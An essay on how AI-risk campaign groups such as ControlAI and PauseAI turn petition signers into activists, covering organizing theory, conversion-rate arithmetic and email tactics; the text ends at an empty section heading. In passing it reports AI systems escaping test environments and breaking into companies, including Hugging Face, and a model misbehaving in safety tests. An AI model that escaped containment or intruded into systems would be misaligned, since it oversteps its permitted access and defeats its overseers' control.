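# Turning AI risk petition signers into lasting activists and constituents

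## Petition signers, mobilizing and organizing

Since 2023, a few non-profit groups have campaigned for governments to slow, restrict or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. They worry about catastrophic risk, the possibility that an AI system that people can no longer control, or one in the wrong hands, might kill vast numbers of people or even end humanity. Members of the public usually take part by signing a petition or open statement, which involves only reading a sentence or two on a web page and entering a name and email address.

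A signer is someone who has put their name to an AI risk petition and done nothing more for the campaign. Campaigners would like signers to do much more, such as writing to their representative repeatedly, attending meetings, running a local group and recruiting neighbours. Trade unions and environmental associations were struggling to move people from signing a form to this kind of involvement long before anyone petitioned about AI.

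### What a campaign gets from a signature

Depending on the form, a signature can supply a name to display, permission to write to the person again, and a postcode.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help prepare a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. That is a small number for a petition, but it made news because of who had signed. Signatures from strangers matter only as a total, and people have to believe that total. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit behind several open letters on AI, puts all published signatures through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by its own vetting team. It labels signatures "verified" only if it has contacted the signers directly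 or they have publicly declared that they signed. An ordinary signature therefore shows little more than a working email address, and doesn't establish whether or where the person votes.

Petition forms tend to put consent to further contact in the small print. Ekō, an organisation that runs online petitions, hosts a sign-up form for the *Pro Human Declaration*, a broad statement about keeping people in charge of AI. Anyone who signs there agrees to hear from Ekō about this campaign and similar ones, and can opt out of its "messages or calls" later. For most campaigns, the lasting product of a petition is the list of email addresses the group may write to. That list belongs to whoever hosts the form, which matters when several organisations promote the same text. Someone who signs through Ekō's form will presumably hear from Ekō, whoever wrote the statement.

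A postcode ties a signer to a particular politician. Ekō's form has fields for an email address, a name and a country, so Ekō learns which country a supporter lives in but not which district. The form for Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, also has a field for a ZIP or postal code, with the caption "Used to send your signature to your district representative." This makes it possible to identify the signer as a constituent, meaning a voter or resident whom a particular lawmaker represents and whose contact the lawmaker's office therefore counts.

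### Where the signers are

The largest well-documented pool of signers comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the day of release. The counter on the statement's own site at one point showed 71,390, including 5,000 from Ekō's version of the petition. The institute's list of open letters shows 134,015. That list also includes a text from March 2026, so the higher figure is probably more recent.

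Other pools are smaller, newer or harder to size. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), the text that people sign through Ekō's form, has an unusually mixed set of endorsers, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and AI risk groups. Ekō wants a million signatures. Team Human launched in autumn 2026 with the backing of online video creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers in total. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Resistbot's *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It's Too Late*, an open letter to the US Congress that people can sign by text message, had 2,756 signers in late October 2026.

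These totals can't be added together, since someone who signed one text may well have signed others. Not every signer is worried about catastrophe. On Team Human's site, creators who signed the same sentence give different reasons for joining. One wants to protect the environment, another wants to fight misinformation, and a third was alarmed by reports that AI models had escaped a test environment and hacked a company. A follow-up email that assumes every signer fears extinction will be wrong for many of them.

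ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, lets visitors to its website send a message to their own lawmakers. By early 2026, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had done so. These people are past the signer stage because they have already contacted a politician.

### The groups

Fewer than 15 paid staff do most of ControlAI's work. They ask lawmakers for meetings, explain the extinction risk and invite them to support the campaign publicly. In Britain, they began by writing cold to every member of both houses of Parliament. ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 110 British lawmakers support the campaign, about half of those it briefed. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries. Voters can also message lawmakers through its public tools, so a lawmaker who meets the staff may hear from voters too.

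PauseAI is a federation of volunteer groups, active since 2023 and now in more than 15 countries. It publicly calls for a pause in the development of advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes put its community in the thousands and its total spending at under $600,000 over three years. They report a campaign that 12 national groups ran together and a London protest with 300 participants, which they call the largest yet on AI safety. PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leaders and approach, and it focuses more on Washington and on protests at the AI companies. People often confuse the two, but figures for one don't apply to the other.

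A newer cross-partisan American group, Humans in Control (2026), aims to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026.

da Rui and Fournes explain the division of labour with a scheme from Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements, who argued in 2001 that a lasting movement needs four roles at once. Citizens hold the concern as a normal thing to hold; reformers work inside institutions; rebels force the issue from the margins; change agents organise the citizens. They place ControlAI among the reformers and PauseAI among the change agents. Since PauseAI holds protests, many people would call it a rebel, and da Rui and Fournes object to that: they treat a protest as a way of showing how many people care, and keep its tone deliberately mainstream. The scheme is a rule of thumb, as they say themselves, and a flattering one for the group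 applying it. It does make clear that PauseAI has taken on the job of turning concerned individuals into an organised body, which is the job a list of signers leaves undone.

### Two ways to treat a list

The standard vocabulary for turning signers into activists comes from the political scientist Hahrie Han, who compared more and less active chapters of American civic associations in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014). Han defines mobilizing as getting as many people as possible to take an action without trying to change their skills or commitment. She calls this transactional, because the group offers an easy opportunity and the person takes it or doesn't. Organizing means developing people's skills, relationships and responsibility so that they keep acting and bring in others. Han calls this transformational, because it changes what people can do and want to do.

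Mobilizers count messages sent and people at protests, while organizers count people who can run a meeting without help. A small central staff with a good database can handle mobilizing, but organizing requires giving real responsibility to volunteers, some of whom will handle it badly. Han also describes "lone wolves", activists who do neither. They rely on information, through research, legal briefs and comments on proposed rules, and don't need other people to take part.

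Jane McAlevey, an American union organizer and scholar, drew a similar but sharper three-way distinction in *No Shortcuts* (2016). In advocacy, professionals such as lawyers, lobbyists and researchers fight on people's behalf, with little involvement from the people themselves. In mobilizing, large numbers of people take part, but staff decide when and why, and the same committed activists come each time. Organizing puts ordinary people in charge and keeps bringing in others who would never call themselves activists. Her model is the workplace, where a union has to win over sceptics as well as enthusiasts, and does so by finding the workers their colleagues already trust.

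Under this scheme, ControlAI's briefings are advocacy and its message tools are mobilizing. PauseAI aims to organize, but it also mobilizes through tools that let a supporter register concern with a politician in a minute.

Han and McAlevey disagree about whether developing existing supporters counts as organizing, which matters for petitions because signers select themselves. A group that trains 20 signers to lead local groups has organized in Han's sense. McAlevey would probably reply that it has only deepened its relations with people who already agreed, and that organizing starts when those 20 go back to a workplace or congregation and win over people who would have ignored the petition. Han's definition fits better where a campaign starts from a list, because it allows for progress with the people already on it, but McAlevey's objection is still a warning that a list has limited reach.

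### A thousand signers, one month

Suppose a group puts a petition about AI online and in a week collects 1,000 signatures, all from people in the United States, with their email addresses and ZIP codes. The group has one employee and a month to follow up with the signers.

An advocate asks nothing more of the signers. The employee puts the number of signers, 1,000, at the top of a two-page briefing and spends four weeks meeting congressional staff.

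On the first Monday, a mobilizer thanks all 1,000 signers by email and makes an "ask", campaigners' term for a specific request to a supporter. The ask is to send their representative a ready-made message, which takes two clicks. Those who ignore it get a reminder with a new subject line. In the third week the mobilizer asks everyone to pass the petition on to friends, and in the fourth holds a phone-in before a committee hearing. If signers send 100 messages and 150 new people sign, the group can see its results at once and has a longer list, but sending the message has not made anyone better at persuading a neighbour.

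An organizer wants to talk to the signers, but half an hour with each of the 1,000 would take 500 hours, about three months of full-time work. So the organizer sorts the list by ZIP code, finds 60 signers in and around one city, and phones them. Twenty-five agree to a one-to-one, a planned conversation in which the organizer finds out why the person signed and settles a next step with them. One has a teenage son who talks to a chatbot half the night, another is a programmer who has lost a job, and a third has read about extinction and has nobody to discuss it with. Twelve come to a meeting at the public library. By the end of the evening, one has agreed to book the room again, another to find out who handles technology in the representative's local office, and two to each call five of the people who didn't answer the phone.

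At the end of that month, the representative has received nothing, and 940 signers elsewhere have heard nothing since they signed. A funder comparing the two reports would pick the mobilizer's, and would be right to if the hearing is next Tuesday. The organizer is betting that in six months the twelve people will have become thirty and will need much less of the employee's time. That bet can fail, because the four volunteers may drift away. One reason to make it anyway, according to da Rui and Fournes, is that a sudden event may briefly open a window for political change, and the capacity to use that window has to exist beforehand. A chapter, which is a local group with its own leaders and regular meetings, can't be built in the week after a disaster.

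### A hundred thousand names or fifty voters

All this assumes that a few dozen active people can matter to a politician, which is far from obvious. da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because no voter has ever raised the subject with her. Even a petition with 100,000 names might not move a politician like her. If every signer lived in the United States and they were spread evenly over the 435 House districts, each member would have about 230 signers in a district of roughly 760,000 people. Signing takes only a minute, and the member can't tell which of the 230 vote or whether any of them will remember the issue by the next election.

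Fifty voters who write, come to a public meeting, and return in the spring to ask what has happened since each give the member much more to go on than each of 230 petition signers does. They live in the district, have spent their own time, and will notice what the member does next. The sociologist Charles Tilly, on whom da Rui and Fournes draw, held that movements impress the powerful by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A petition is strong on unity and numbers but shows almost no commitment. The opposite guess is also reasonable, since an office might dismiss the fifty as people it always hears from and notice a petition because the names on it are new.

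## How many signers take a second step

Fifty voters who return in the spring have to come from somewhere, and for an AI campaign the obvious place to look is its list of signers. Most people on the list will drop out along the way. Campaigners call this a funnel, because fewer people take each step than took the one before. The share of people at one step who take the next is the conversion rate. If N people sign and the successive conversion rates are c₁, c₂ and so on, then

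people at step k = N × c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

Each rate applies only to the people who got as far as the previous step.

### Which rate to work on

Suppose 10,000 people sign a petition and 40% of them open the first email. Of those 4,000, 10% write to their representative. Of those 400, 5% come to a meeting, and half of those 20 return for the next one, leaving the campaign with ten regulars.

Doubling any one of these rates would double the ten regulars, but the lowest rate matters most because it has the most room to grow. If every signer opened the email, there would be 25 regulars, and if everyone at the first meeting came back, there would be 20. If everyone who wrote to their representative came to a meeting, there would be 200. Raising the email rate by five percentage points would add about one regular, while raising the first-meeting attendance rate by five points would add ten. The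 campaign could also add ten by collecting another 10,000 signatures, but finding 20 more people for the first meeting is probably easier.

Comparing the rates at each step can suggest where to look for improvements, but it can also mislead. A rate may be low because the step is hard, and if an employee can double the email rate in an afternoon with a better subject line, that should come first. The rates also depend on each other. If a famous video creator promotes the petition and doubles the number of signers, many of the new signers will be fans with little interest in AI, and the later rates will fall.

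### Sympathy and turnout

The best-known study of these losses is Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema's *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), about a large 1983 demonstration against the planned deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands. It separates four steps towards taking part. A person has to sympathise with the cause, then be targeted by the movement's attempts to mobilize people, then want to go, and finally overcome obstacles such as illness or work. According to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join movements, 74% of the people sampled in the study opposed the missiles and 4% went to the demonstration, or about one opponent in 18.

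The drop from 74 to 4 happened over three steps, so no single step had to lose nearly everyone. If each step had kept the same share of people, about 38%, the numbers would have been 74, 28, 11 and 4. The people who went to the demonstration had been in contact with the movement and knew others who were going. They also thought it would do some modest good by pushing the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race, even if the missiles came anyway.

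Klandermans calls winning people over to a movement's aims "consensus mobilization" and getting them to take part "action mobilization". A petition about AI mostly finds people who already agree and gives the group a way to contact them. Signers must still want to take part and be able to.

A turnout of 4% was a good result. Klandermans (2015) writes in *Collective Action* that even mass mobilization rarely involves more than a few percent of a population. Surveys in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010 found that 25–26% of people had signed a petition in the previous year and 6–7% had joined a lawful demonstration. Even if every demonstrator had also signed a petition, only about a quarter of signers would have demonstrated in the same year, for any cause.

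Campaigns also lose people before they sign. *Micromobilization* recounts a later study by Oegema and Klandermans (1994) of a petition to the Dutch government against the same missiles. Of the people who had said they meant to sign, 18.2% changed their minds within several months and 14.8% of the rest never signed, so about 70% signed. Both groups of non-signers were only weakly committed. Those who changed their minds also lacked support from the people around them, and those who never got round to signing had little contact with people who had signed.

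Sympathisers can have mundane reasons for not taking part. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, residents formed a group to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up. Only 13% of the residents who agreed with its goals took part. Walsh and Warland (1983) found that, of the other 87%, 26% had not known that the group existed, 8% had never been invited, and 18% were busy with family or personal matters. Just 5% said that others could do the work. Collective action theorists would expect that reason, since everyone benefits from a closed plant whether or not they helped to close it, but few people like to admit to it. A group with an email list can at least tell its sympathisers that it exists and invite them to take part.

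### Coming back to sign again

Signing another petition takes far less effort than attending a demonstration, and the best evidence on how many signers do it comes from the petition site Change.org. *How Activists Are Both Born and Made* (Huang, Suh and colleagues, 2015) took a 1% sample of the accounts opened between January 2010 and April 2011. After removing faulty records and people who had never signed anything, it tracked the signatures of the remaining 21,280 users until September 2014. It treated signatures less than an hour apart as one session, so signing four petitions in one sitting counted as a single visit.

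A third of the users signed one petition and never signed another. Some others signed several in their first session and did not return. The remaining 11,810 (about 55%) came back for at least one more session. Most users, 77%, signed a single petition in their first session, and they most resemble the signers of an AI petition. Of this group, 52% came back, 22% had more than five sessions and 8% more than twenty.

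These figures imply that users were least likely to return after their first session. About half of the single-petition users came back for a second session. The average rate for each return then works out at about 80% between the second session and the sixth, and about 93% between the sixth and the twenty-first. The rates would rise in this way even if nobody's commitment changed, because the least interested people leave first. So they don't establish that people will stay of their own accord once an organizer gets them to come back.

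Huang and colleagues tested both explanations and found support for each. Users who signed five or more petitions in their first session were much more likely to come back (76%), and 22% of them went on to have more than twenty sessions, so part of the difference was there from the first day. But users also changed. Each time a person's number of sessions doubled, the gaps between their sessions shrank by about 8%. That is a small effect, while stable differences between people accounted for 43% of the variation in the gaps.

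The researchers also interviewed 14 signers, who rarely went to Change.org unprompted. They came back when an email or a Facebook post invited them to sign something, and several thought the site had learned which subjects they cared about. One said that petitions about animals kept arriving.

An AI group should expect less than 52%. The Change.org figure covers more than three years and petitions on every subject, and the site chose which ones to send to each user. A group that campaigns on one issue has far fewer petitions to offer. The sample also consists of early users, who may well have been keener on petitions than later ones. Change.org had about 70 million users when Huang and colleagues wrote, and it later claimed more than 230 million (Bright 2019). The second step counted here was only another signature, a much smaller commitment than writing to a lawmaker in one's own words.

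In the study, the 4.6% of users who signed more than 100 times made just over half of all signatures, averaging 205 each, so an average over all users would describe hardly any of them.

### ControlAI's senders

Among the AI groups, ControlAI comes closest to publishing a second-step figure. By its own count, 30,000 or more people used its tools to send lawmakers more than 160,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2026. An assessment of its British campaign by lgonza and a co-author (2026) put ControlAI's list at more than 200,000 addresses around May 2026, a quarter of them British and the rest American. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they disclose that ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. These ties matter more for their verdict that ControlAI is among the best places to donate than for the size of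 the list, which only ControlAI could know.

The number of senders was 15% of the number of addresses, and senders averaged a little over five messages each. Both figures need careful interpretation, although they look impressive.

At most about 15% of the people on the May list had written to a lawmaker by January. The share is lower if some senders never joined the list. But the list was presumably smaller in January, and the count of senders could not include people who joined in the spring. If the list had 150,000 addresses in January and included every sender, the rate then would have been 20%.

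The order of events matters more, because a visitor to ControlAI's website can write to a lawmaker as a first step, without having signed anything. If half of the 30,000 people who wrote joined the list this way, then 15,000 of the other 185,000 people on the list went on to write. That would be a conversion rate of 8%, about half of the headline figure, and the published totals don't rule it out.

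An average of five messages a person could come from supporters who wrote only once or twice. An American has two senators and one representative, so someone who contacts all three in one sitting sends three messages. If most senders did that, they averaged fewer than two sittings each. The signatures on Change.org suggest that a small group may instead have sent about half the messages. If 27,000 people wrote to three lawmakers once and never returned, they sent 81,000 messages, and the other 3,000 sent 79,000, or about 26 each. The totals fit either account, but in the second case ControlAI has 3,000 people worth phoning this week.

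A quarter of the list's 200,000 subscribers, or 50,000, are British, and lgonza reports that they have sent more than 10,000 emails. If nobody wrote twice, about one in five has written. If the writers sent five emails each, about one in 25 has. Either rate would be respectable, but each would require a different plan.

lgonza's comparison with other British campaigns offers one outside yardstick. Greenpeace UK's Project Climate Vote collected 223,737 pledges from voters, largely by knocking on doors, and its supporters sent 10,315 emails to election candidates. At one email each, fewer than 5% of the people who pledged wrote to a candidate. ControlAI's 15% looks much better, but someone who makes a promise on the doorstep hasn't gone looking for a campaign, whereas ControlAI's website offers every visitor a way to write to a lawmaker. Greenpeace also trained 2,500 volunteers, about one for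 every 90 pledges. That ratio says little about conversion, since volunteers probably collected many of the pledges themselves.

### The London march

In February 2026, PauseAI held a protest in London that marched from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. The organisers counted 300 people, though da Rui and Fournes, writing on behalf of PauseAI, elsewhere say only "hundreds". Only a handful of people took part in PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023.

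The growth is real, but 300 can't be turned into a conversion rate because nobody has published how many supporters were invited or how many of the marchers were already on a list. PauseAI also organised the march jointly with groups that campaign against present-day harms from AI, so some of the 300 came for other reasons. da Rui and Fournes report that these people came round to the idea of a pause during the citizens' assembly that closed the day, so the march may also have been a first step for some of them.

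As a rough guide to scale, if all 300 had come from a list as large as ControlAI's British one, they would have been 0.6% of it. The Dutch peace movement brought out about 5% of the people who agreed with it, but it could recruit through local organisations and activist circles that AI groups have only begun to build. Klandermans also points out that people who expect a low turnout at a march are less willing to go, which makes the expectation come true.

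### What the groups have not counted

A campaign most needs to know its repeat-action rate, the share of people who act once and then act again within a fixed period, such as six months. No AI group has published one. ControlAI could calculate its rate from its records by counting how many of its 30,000 senders wrote on two or more separate days.

Cohort retention is missing too. A cohort is everyone who joined in the same month, and retention is the share of them still active three, six or twelve months later. Without it, new signers can hide the loss of earlier ones. Suppose a group gains 10,000 signers every month, and 5% of them write to a lawmaker straight away and then do nothing more. Its reports will show 500 writers every month, which a funder could easily mistake for the same 500 people writing repeatedly. Following the January signers through the year would show that none of them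 wrote again. A group has to know when people leave before it can find out why.

There is just as little data on how many signers become volunteers. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer with PauseAI, according to da Rui and Fournes, and the French chapter has more than a hundred paying members. They don't report how many of the applicants had first signed a petition or sent an email, or how many went on to do any work. PauseAI had no way to track participation until it recently started using Activoice, a tool for emailing representatives, and it is still setting up a database to record contacts and responses.

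That database may show that the organisation itself causes some of the lowest conversion rates. Da Rui and Fournes write that newcomers are arriving faster than the federation can take them in, although some chapters still have room. If applicants give up after waiting six weeks for a reply, the low rate reflects the delay rather than a lack of commitment. More signatures would only lengthen the queue, while a volunteer who answers applications within two days might raise the rate considerably.

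ControlAI already measures conversion carefully among politicians. Its success rate of about one half with the British politicians it briefs excludes those who were already supporters and those who signed without a meeting. A comparable figure for the public would be the share of each month's new list members who write to a lawmaker within, say, 90 days, excluding anyone who had already written to one when they joined.

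## Email after the signature

A group that wants people who signed in January to write to a lawmaker by April will do much of the persuading by email. Signers usually see a thank-you page, then receive an email to confirm their address, a short automated series that introduces the group, and a regular newsletter. When something urgent happens, the group sends an alert between newsletters. AI groups publish their forms and newsletters but generally not their automated emails, so outsiders can see only part of this sequence.

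### The first few minutes

Every signer sees the thank-you page as soon as they submit the form, while later emails reach only people who agreed to receive them and whose mail provider lets them through. Campaigners therefore use the page to ask signers to do something else right away, usually to share the petition, donate or write to a lawmaker. Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group, uses the thank-you page of *Tell Lawmakers*, its petition for a congressional hearing on AI companies, to ask signers to share the petition with friends and family.

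Sharing a petition is easy, but it often adds few people. Suppose one signer in ten shares it, and every two shares bring in one new signer on average. A thousand signers would then grow to about 1,053, even after the new signers share it too. If the group instead asked the thousand to write to their representative and 5% did, it would have 50 messages within minutes. Either way, it can count the results immediately. The page people see after signing fails if they close the tab, or if the group uses its best moment to ask for something that achieves little.

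The emails the group may send next depend on what the signer agreed to. WeMove Europe, which counts more than 700,000 people in its community, launched the petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) in August with PauseAI as its partner. WeMove wants the EU to make companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe before building or releasing them, and to lead work on a temporary pause that would last until countries have drafted a global treaty.

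To sign, people must choose yes or no when asked whether they want to find out if the campaign succeeds. A "yes" also covers news of other campaigns and requests for donations. If they choose "no", WeMove sends them no updates and deletes their data after the campaign. The wording probably produces more subscribers, since most people who sign a petition would like to know how it turns out. But the first email on another subject will surprise some of them. WeMove promises not to share data with third parties without permission, so PauseAI can reach most of these signers only if WeMove writes to them on its behalf.

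Some groups then send a confirmation email with a link that people must click to join the list. A click shows that the address works and that its owner wants the emails, and the group learns what share of signers confirm. But the group loses willing supporters whose confirmation email lands in a spam folder. WeMove sends these emails only where the law requires them, which probably gives it a longer list with more mistyped addresses.

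Those addresses can hurt delivery to the rest of the list, because mail providers judge senders by how recipients react. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have told bulk senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. A group that emails 50,000 Gmail users must therefore keep complaints under 150 or risk not reaching the other inboxes. People who have forgotten that they signed are presumably the most likely to complain, which is a good reason to email signers within a day or two of signing.

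### Introducing the group

A welcome series is a set of automated emails, sent over the first week or two, in which the group thanks signers, introduces itself and makes one or two small requests. The group learns which links each person clicks. AI groups could also use an early email to ask signers what worries them most, since their reasons for signing vary so much. The series can fail if the group writes it for one imagined signer or asks for money too soon. It can also overlap with the newsletter, so a new signer gets three emails in two days.

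At PauseAI, people do much of this work. According to a 2025 description of how PauseAI handles sign-ups, the automated message goes to its onboarding team. Volunteers on the team then contact the newcomer by email or on Discord, the chat platform where PauseAI does most of its work, and invite them to a one-to-one call. Volunteers also host a welcome call every two weeks.

A personal reply is warmer than an automated one, but it takes time. PauseAI advertises the onboarding role at two to five hours a week. If each of its 200 or so monthly applicants needs an hour, PauseAI would need between nine and 23 volunteers to keep up. An automated email could at least tell applicants when to expect a reply.

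According to its privacy policy, PauseAI (2026) stores details from its join form, including the person's country, in its own database and may pass them to the national chapter. Newsletter subscribers sign up to a separate list on Substack, a newsletter platform. Someone can therefore join PauseAI and never receive the newsletter, or read it for years without hearing from the onboarding team.

The best-known evidence on how to write such emails is Hahrie Han's *Does the Content of Political Appeals Matter in Motivating Participation?* (2009), an experiment that randomly varied whether an appeal included personal information about the person making it. More people responded when it did. Han's explanation, drawn from social psychology, is that people tend to like someone who confides in them and want to give something back. A welcome email could apply this by having a named volunteer explain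 why they began to worry about AI. PauseAI already advises its members to share personal stories. But this is a single experiment, and politicians have since filled inboxes with confessional emails, so the effect may be weaker now.

### How often to write

ControlAI sends a weekly newsletter to people who sign up on its website, and promises them AI news, updates on its own work and "emails to act". The newsletter is on Substack, and Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 167 issues. The five most recent all lead with AI attacks or security flaws, under headlines such as "Wikipedia Hit by Rogue AI Attack". ControlAI doesn't appear to publish its action emails in the same way, so outsiders can't tell how many a new subscriber receives or in what order.

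A newsletter is meant to keep signers familiar with the issue and the group before the next request. The group can see opens, clicks and unsubscribes, but opens have become a poor measure of readership. Since 2021, Apple's mail app has been able to load an email's images in advance, which registers as an open even if nobody reads the message. Clicks are more reliable, but people can read a newsletter every week and never click.

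M+R, an American consultancy, compiles annual benchmarks from nonprofits' own data. In recent editions, nonprofits sent each subscriber an average of around 60 emails a year. ControlAI's newsletter alone accounts for 52, so its action emails probably take it above the average. PauseAI's newsletter is monthly, and PauseAI US writes less often still. Reletter's *PauseAI US* lists four issues between August 2025 and February 2026. With gaps of up to three months, some readers will have forgotten who is writing to them. But too many emails cause fatigue, and people unsubscribe or stop reading.

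In M+R's figures, emails that ask for an advocacy action, such as writing to a politician, typically get a response from a few percent of recipients at most, and fundraising emails from about one in a thousand or fewer. If 2% of ControlAI's 200,000 subscribers responded to one email, that would be 4,000 responses.

### When the news breaks

Groups send urgent alerts after a major event, when readers have already heard the news and may want to know what they can do. Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI has built the first version of a rapid-response system and used it once, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to it to repair the flaws.

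The alert was probably PauseAI's *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*, which appeared in its newsletter the same week. For more than a thousand words, the article describes what Mythos can do and how it misbehaved in safety tests, and argues for a pause. At the very end, PauseAI asks readers to write to their politician, join, find a local chapter and protest. Many readers will have stopped before then, and the rest have four things to choose from. A single request near the top would probably have produced more letters.

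PauseAI was fast. The Future of Life Institute, whose monthly newsletter goes to more than 70,000 people, covered Mythos in its 1 May issue, as one item in a nine-minute read. Many volunteers told PauseAI that its alert had helped them understand the issue and explain it to others. That matters because PauseAI relies on volunteers to persuade the people around them, but it hasn't published how many readers wrote to a politician. Writing quickly can also make an alert less accurate. One commenter, who otherwise approved of the alert, objected that PauseAI had been uncharitable in dismissing Anthropic's repair programme as "damage control".

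A few months later, PauseAI missed a similar chance. Its article *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns* reported that a leading AI company now thought the world should have the option of a pause, but did not ask readers to do anything. Instead, a reader urged others in the comments to contact their lawmakers that day.

PauseAI's next response was better suited to an urgent email. After an AI system escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, PauseAI published *Write to your representative*. On this page, PauseAI asks readers only to write a short personal email, which takes five minutes, and gives links for finding the right politician.

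Those links matter because an alert can easily send people to the wrong lawmaker. PauseAI's newsletter list may hold only email addresses, which would explain why the Mythos alert said just "your politician". WeMove records each signer's country. Its menu includes Britain, Norway and Switzerland, which elect no members of the European Parliament, so WeMove would need to leave signers from those countries out of any email asking people to write to one. ControlAI's letter page for Americans has a link that lets visitors from elsewhere choose their own region.

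A supporter on several lists could have received urgent appeals in April, July and August. In September, after a resignation set off a surge of interest in AI safety, PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, published a forum post telling people to "drop everything" for a few days. The events were serious, but each urgent appeal probably makes the next one easier to ignore. Appeals also bring in people who need a reply. When a reader offered to help, Fournes replied that PauseAI would try to get back to them as soon as possible.

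### Testing one email against another

Campaigners are often bad at guessing which email will work. In 2012, Joshua Green reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that the Obama campaign tested fundraising emails on small samples of its list, and that staff who tried to pick the winners in advance did poorly. For one email, the campaign projected that the weakest version would raise about $400,000. The version it sent, with the subject line "I will be outspent", raised more than $2.6 million.

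To run such a test, a group splits its list at random and sends each half a different version. If one version goes to January's signers and the other to February's, any difference in response may come from the people rather than the emails. The group should also decide in advance which outcome to compare, because an email platform may report opens, clicks, completed actions, donations and unsubscribes. If five independent measures each have a 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will. Ending the test as soon as one version is doing better also raises the risk of a false result.

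The group also needs enough people. Suppose 2% of recipients normally write to their representative after an email, and the group hopes that a new version will raise this to 2.5%. The number needed in each half is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between p₁ and p₂. With rates of 0.02 and 0.025, the test needs about 13,800 people in each half, or 27,600 altogether.

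ControlAI could run this test using only its 50,000 British subscribers, but a group with 5,000 addresses could not. With 2,500 people in each half, the smaller group would expect 50 responses to the old version and 62 or 63 to the new one. It would have only about a 22% chance of a statistically significant result, and about 12% of the time the old version would come out ahead by luck. With a list that size, it could reliably detect only a much larger improvement, such as a rise in the response rate from 2% to about 3.3%. A small group is therefore better off testing big changes, such as a three-line note from a local volunteer against its usual designed email.

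### Easy asks win on clicks

Suppose a group emails 10,000 people asking them to sign another petition, and 6% do. It emails another 10,000 asking them to phone their representative's office, and 0.5% do. That is 600 signatures and 50 calls. If the group always chooses the request with the higher response rate, it will send petitions next month too, and could end up making only easy requests without ever deciding to. After a year, the people who would have phoned will have been asked only to sign petitions, and some of them will have left.

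One safeguard is to compare only emails that make the same ask, and to decide separately which asks to make and in what order. Microcommit, which sends people small weekly tasks for reducing AI risk, deliberately starts with easy ones. Another safeguard is to measure a later outcome than clicks, because an alarming subject line may bring more people to the page but lead to fewer finished letters. The group could also check after 90 days which half of the list has more people still taking action.

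lgonza estimates that the 10,000 or more emails from ControlAI's British subscribers directly led between five and ten parliamentarians to sign its statement. That is roughly one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about one for every two politicians ControlAI briefs. The estimate doesn't count politicians who agreed to a briefing because constituents had written to them, and prompting those briefings may be the emails' more important effect.

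### Comparing email with no email

A test of two emails can't show whether either was worth sending, because some of the people who responded would have acted anyway. To find out, a group has to choose some people at random not to email and compare them with the rest. The political scientist David Nickerson did this in 13 field experiments with 232,716 people in total, reported in *Does Email Boost Turnout?* (2007). Organisations sent some people emails encouraging them to register or vote, and sent the others nothing. The emails had no detectable effect on registration or turnout.

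Clicks would have been a poor guide here, since people may well have opened the emails and followed the links without changing their behaviour. The sender may also matter. Neil Malhotra, Melissa Michelson and Ali Adam Valenzuela found in *Emails from Official Sources Can Increase Turnout* (2012) that emails from a Californian county's registrar of voters raised turnout by about half a percentage point, while similar messages from a less official-sounding sender had no clear effect. An AI group that few people have heard of is more like the second sender, at least until its newsletter has made it familiar.

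Voting is a hard test for email because people have to remember to do it days later and usually have to leave the house. They can write to a lawmaker on the same screen a minute after the email arrives. Nickerson's results are therefore more discouraging for emails that ask people to attend marches and meetings than for emails that ask them to write letters.

Even a convenient email can do harm if it leaves people with something to finish later. In *The Cost of Convenience* (2011), Elizabeth Bennion and Nickerson tested emails that directed university students to an online voter registration tool. Students who received them were slightly less likely to register. The tool produced a form that students still had to print, sign and post, and Bennion and Nickerson argue that some put this off and never did it, when they might otherwise have registered in person.

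ControlAI's tools differ in how much they leave to the supporter. With *Mail your Congress Members*, an American types in an address, and ControlAI generates a letter and mails a paper copy to that person's representatives. For people in some other countries, *Write to your representative* provides a template with blanks for their name and constituency, which they have to complete and send themselves. Some will intend to send it later and forget, and because the letters don't pass through ControlAI, it can't tell who sent one.

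## The engagement ladder and escalating asks

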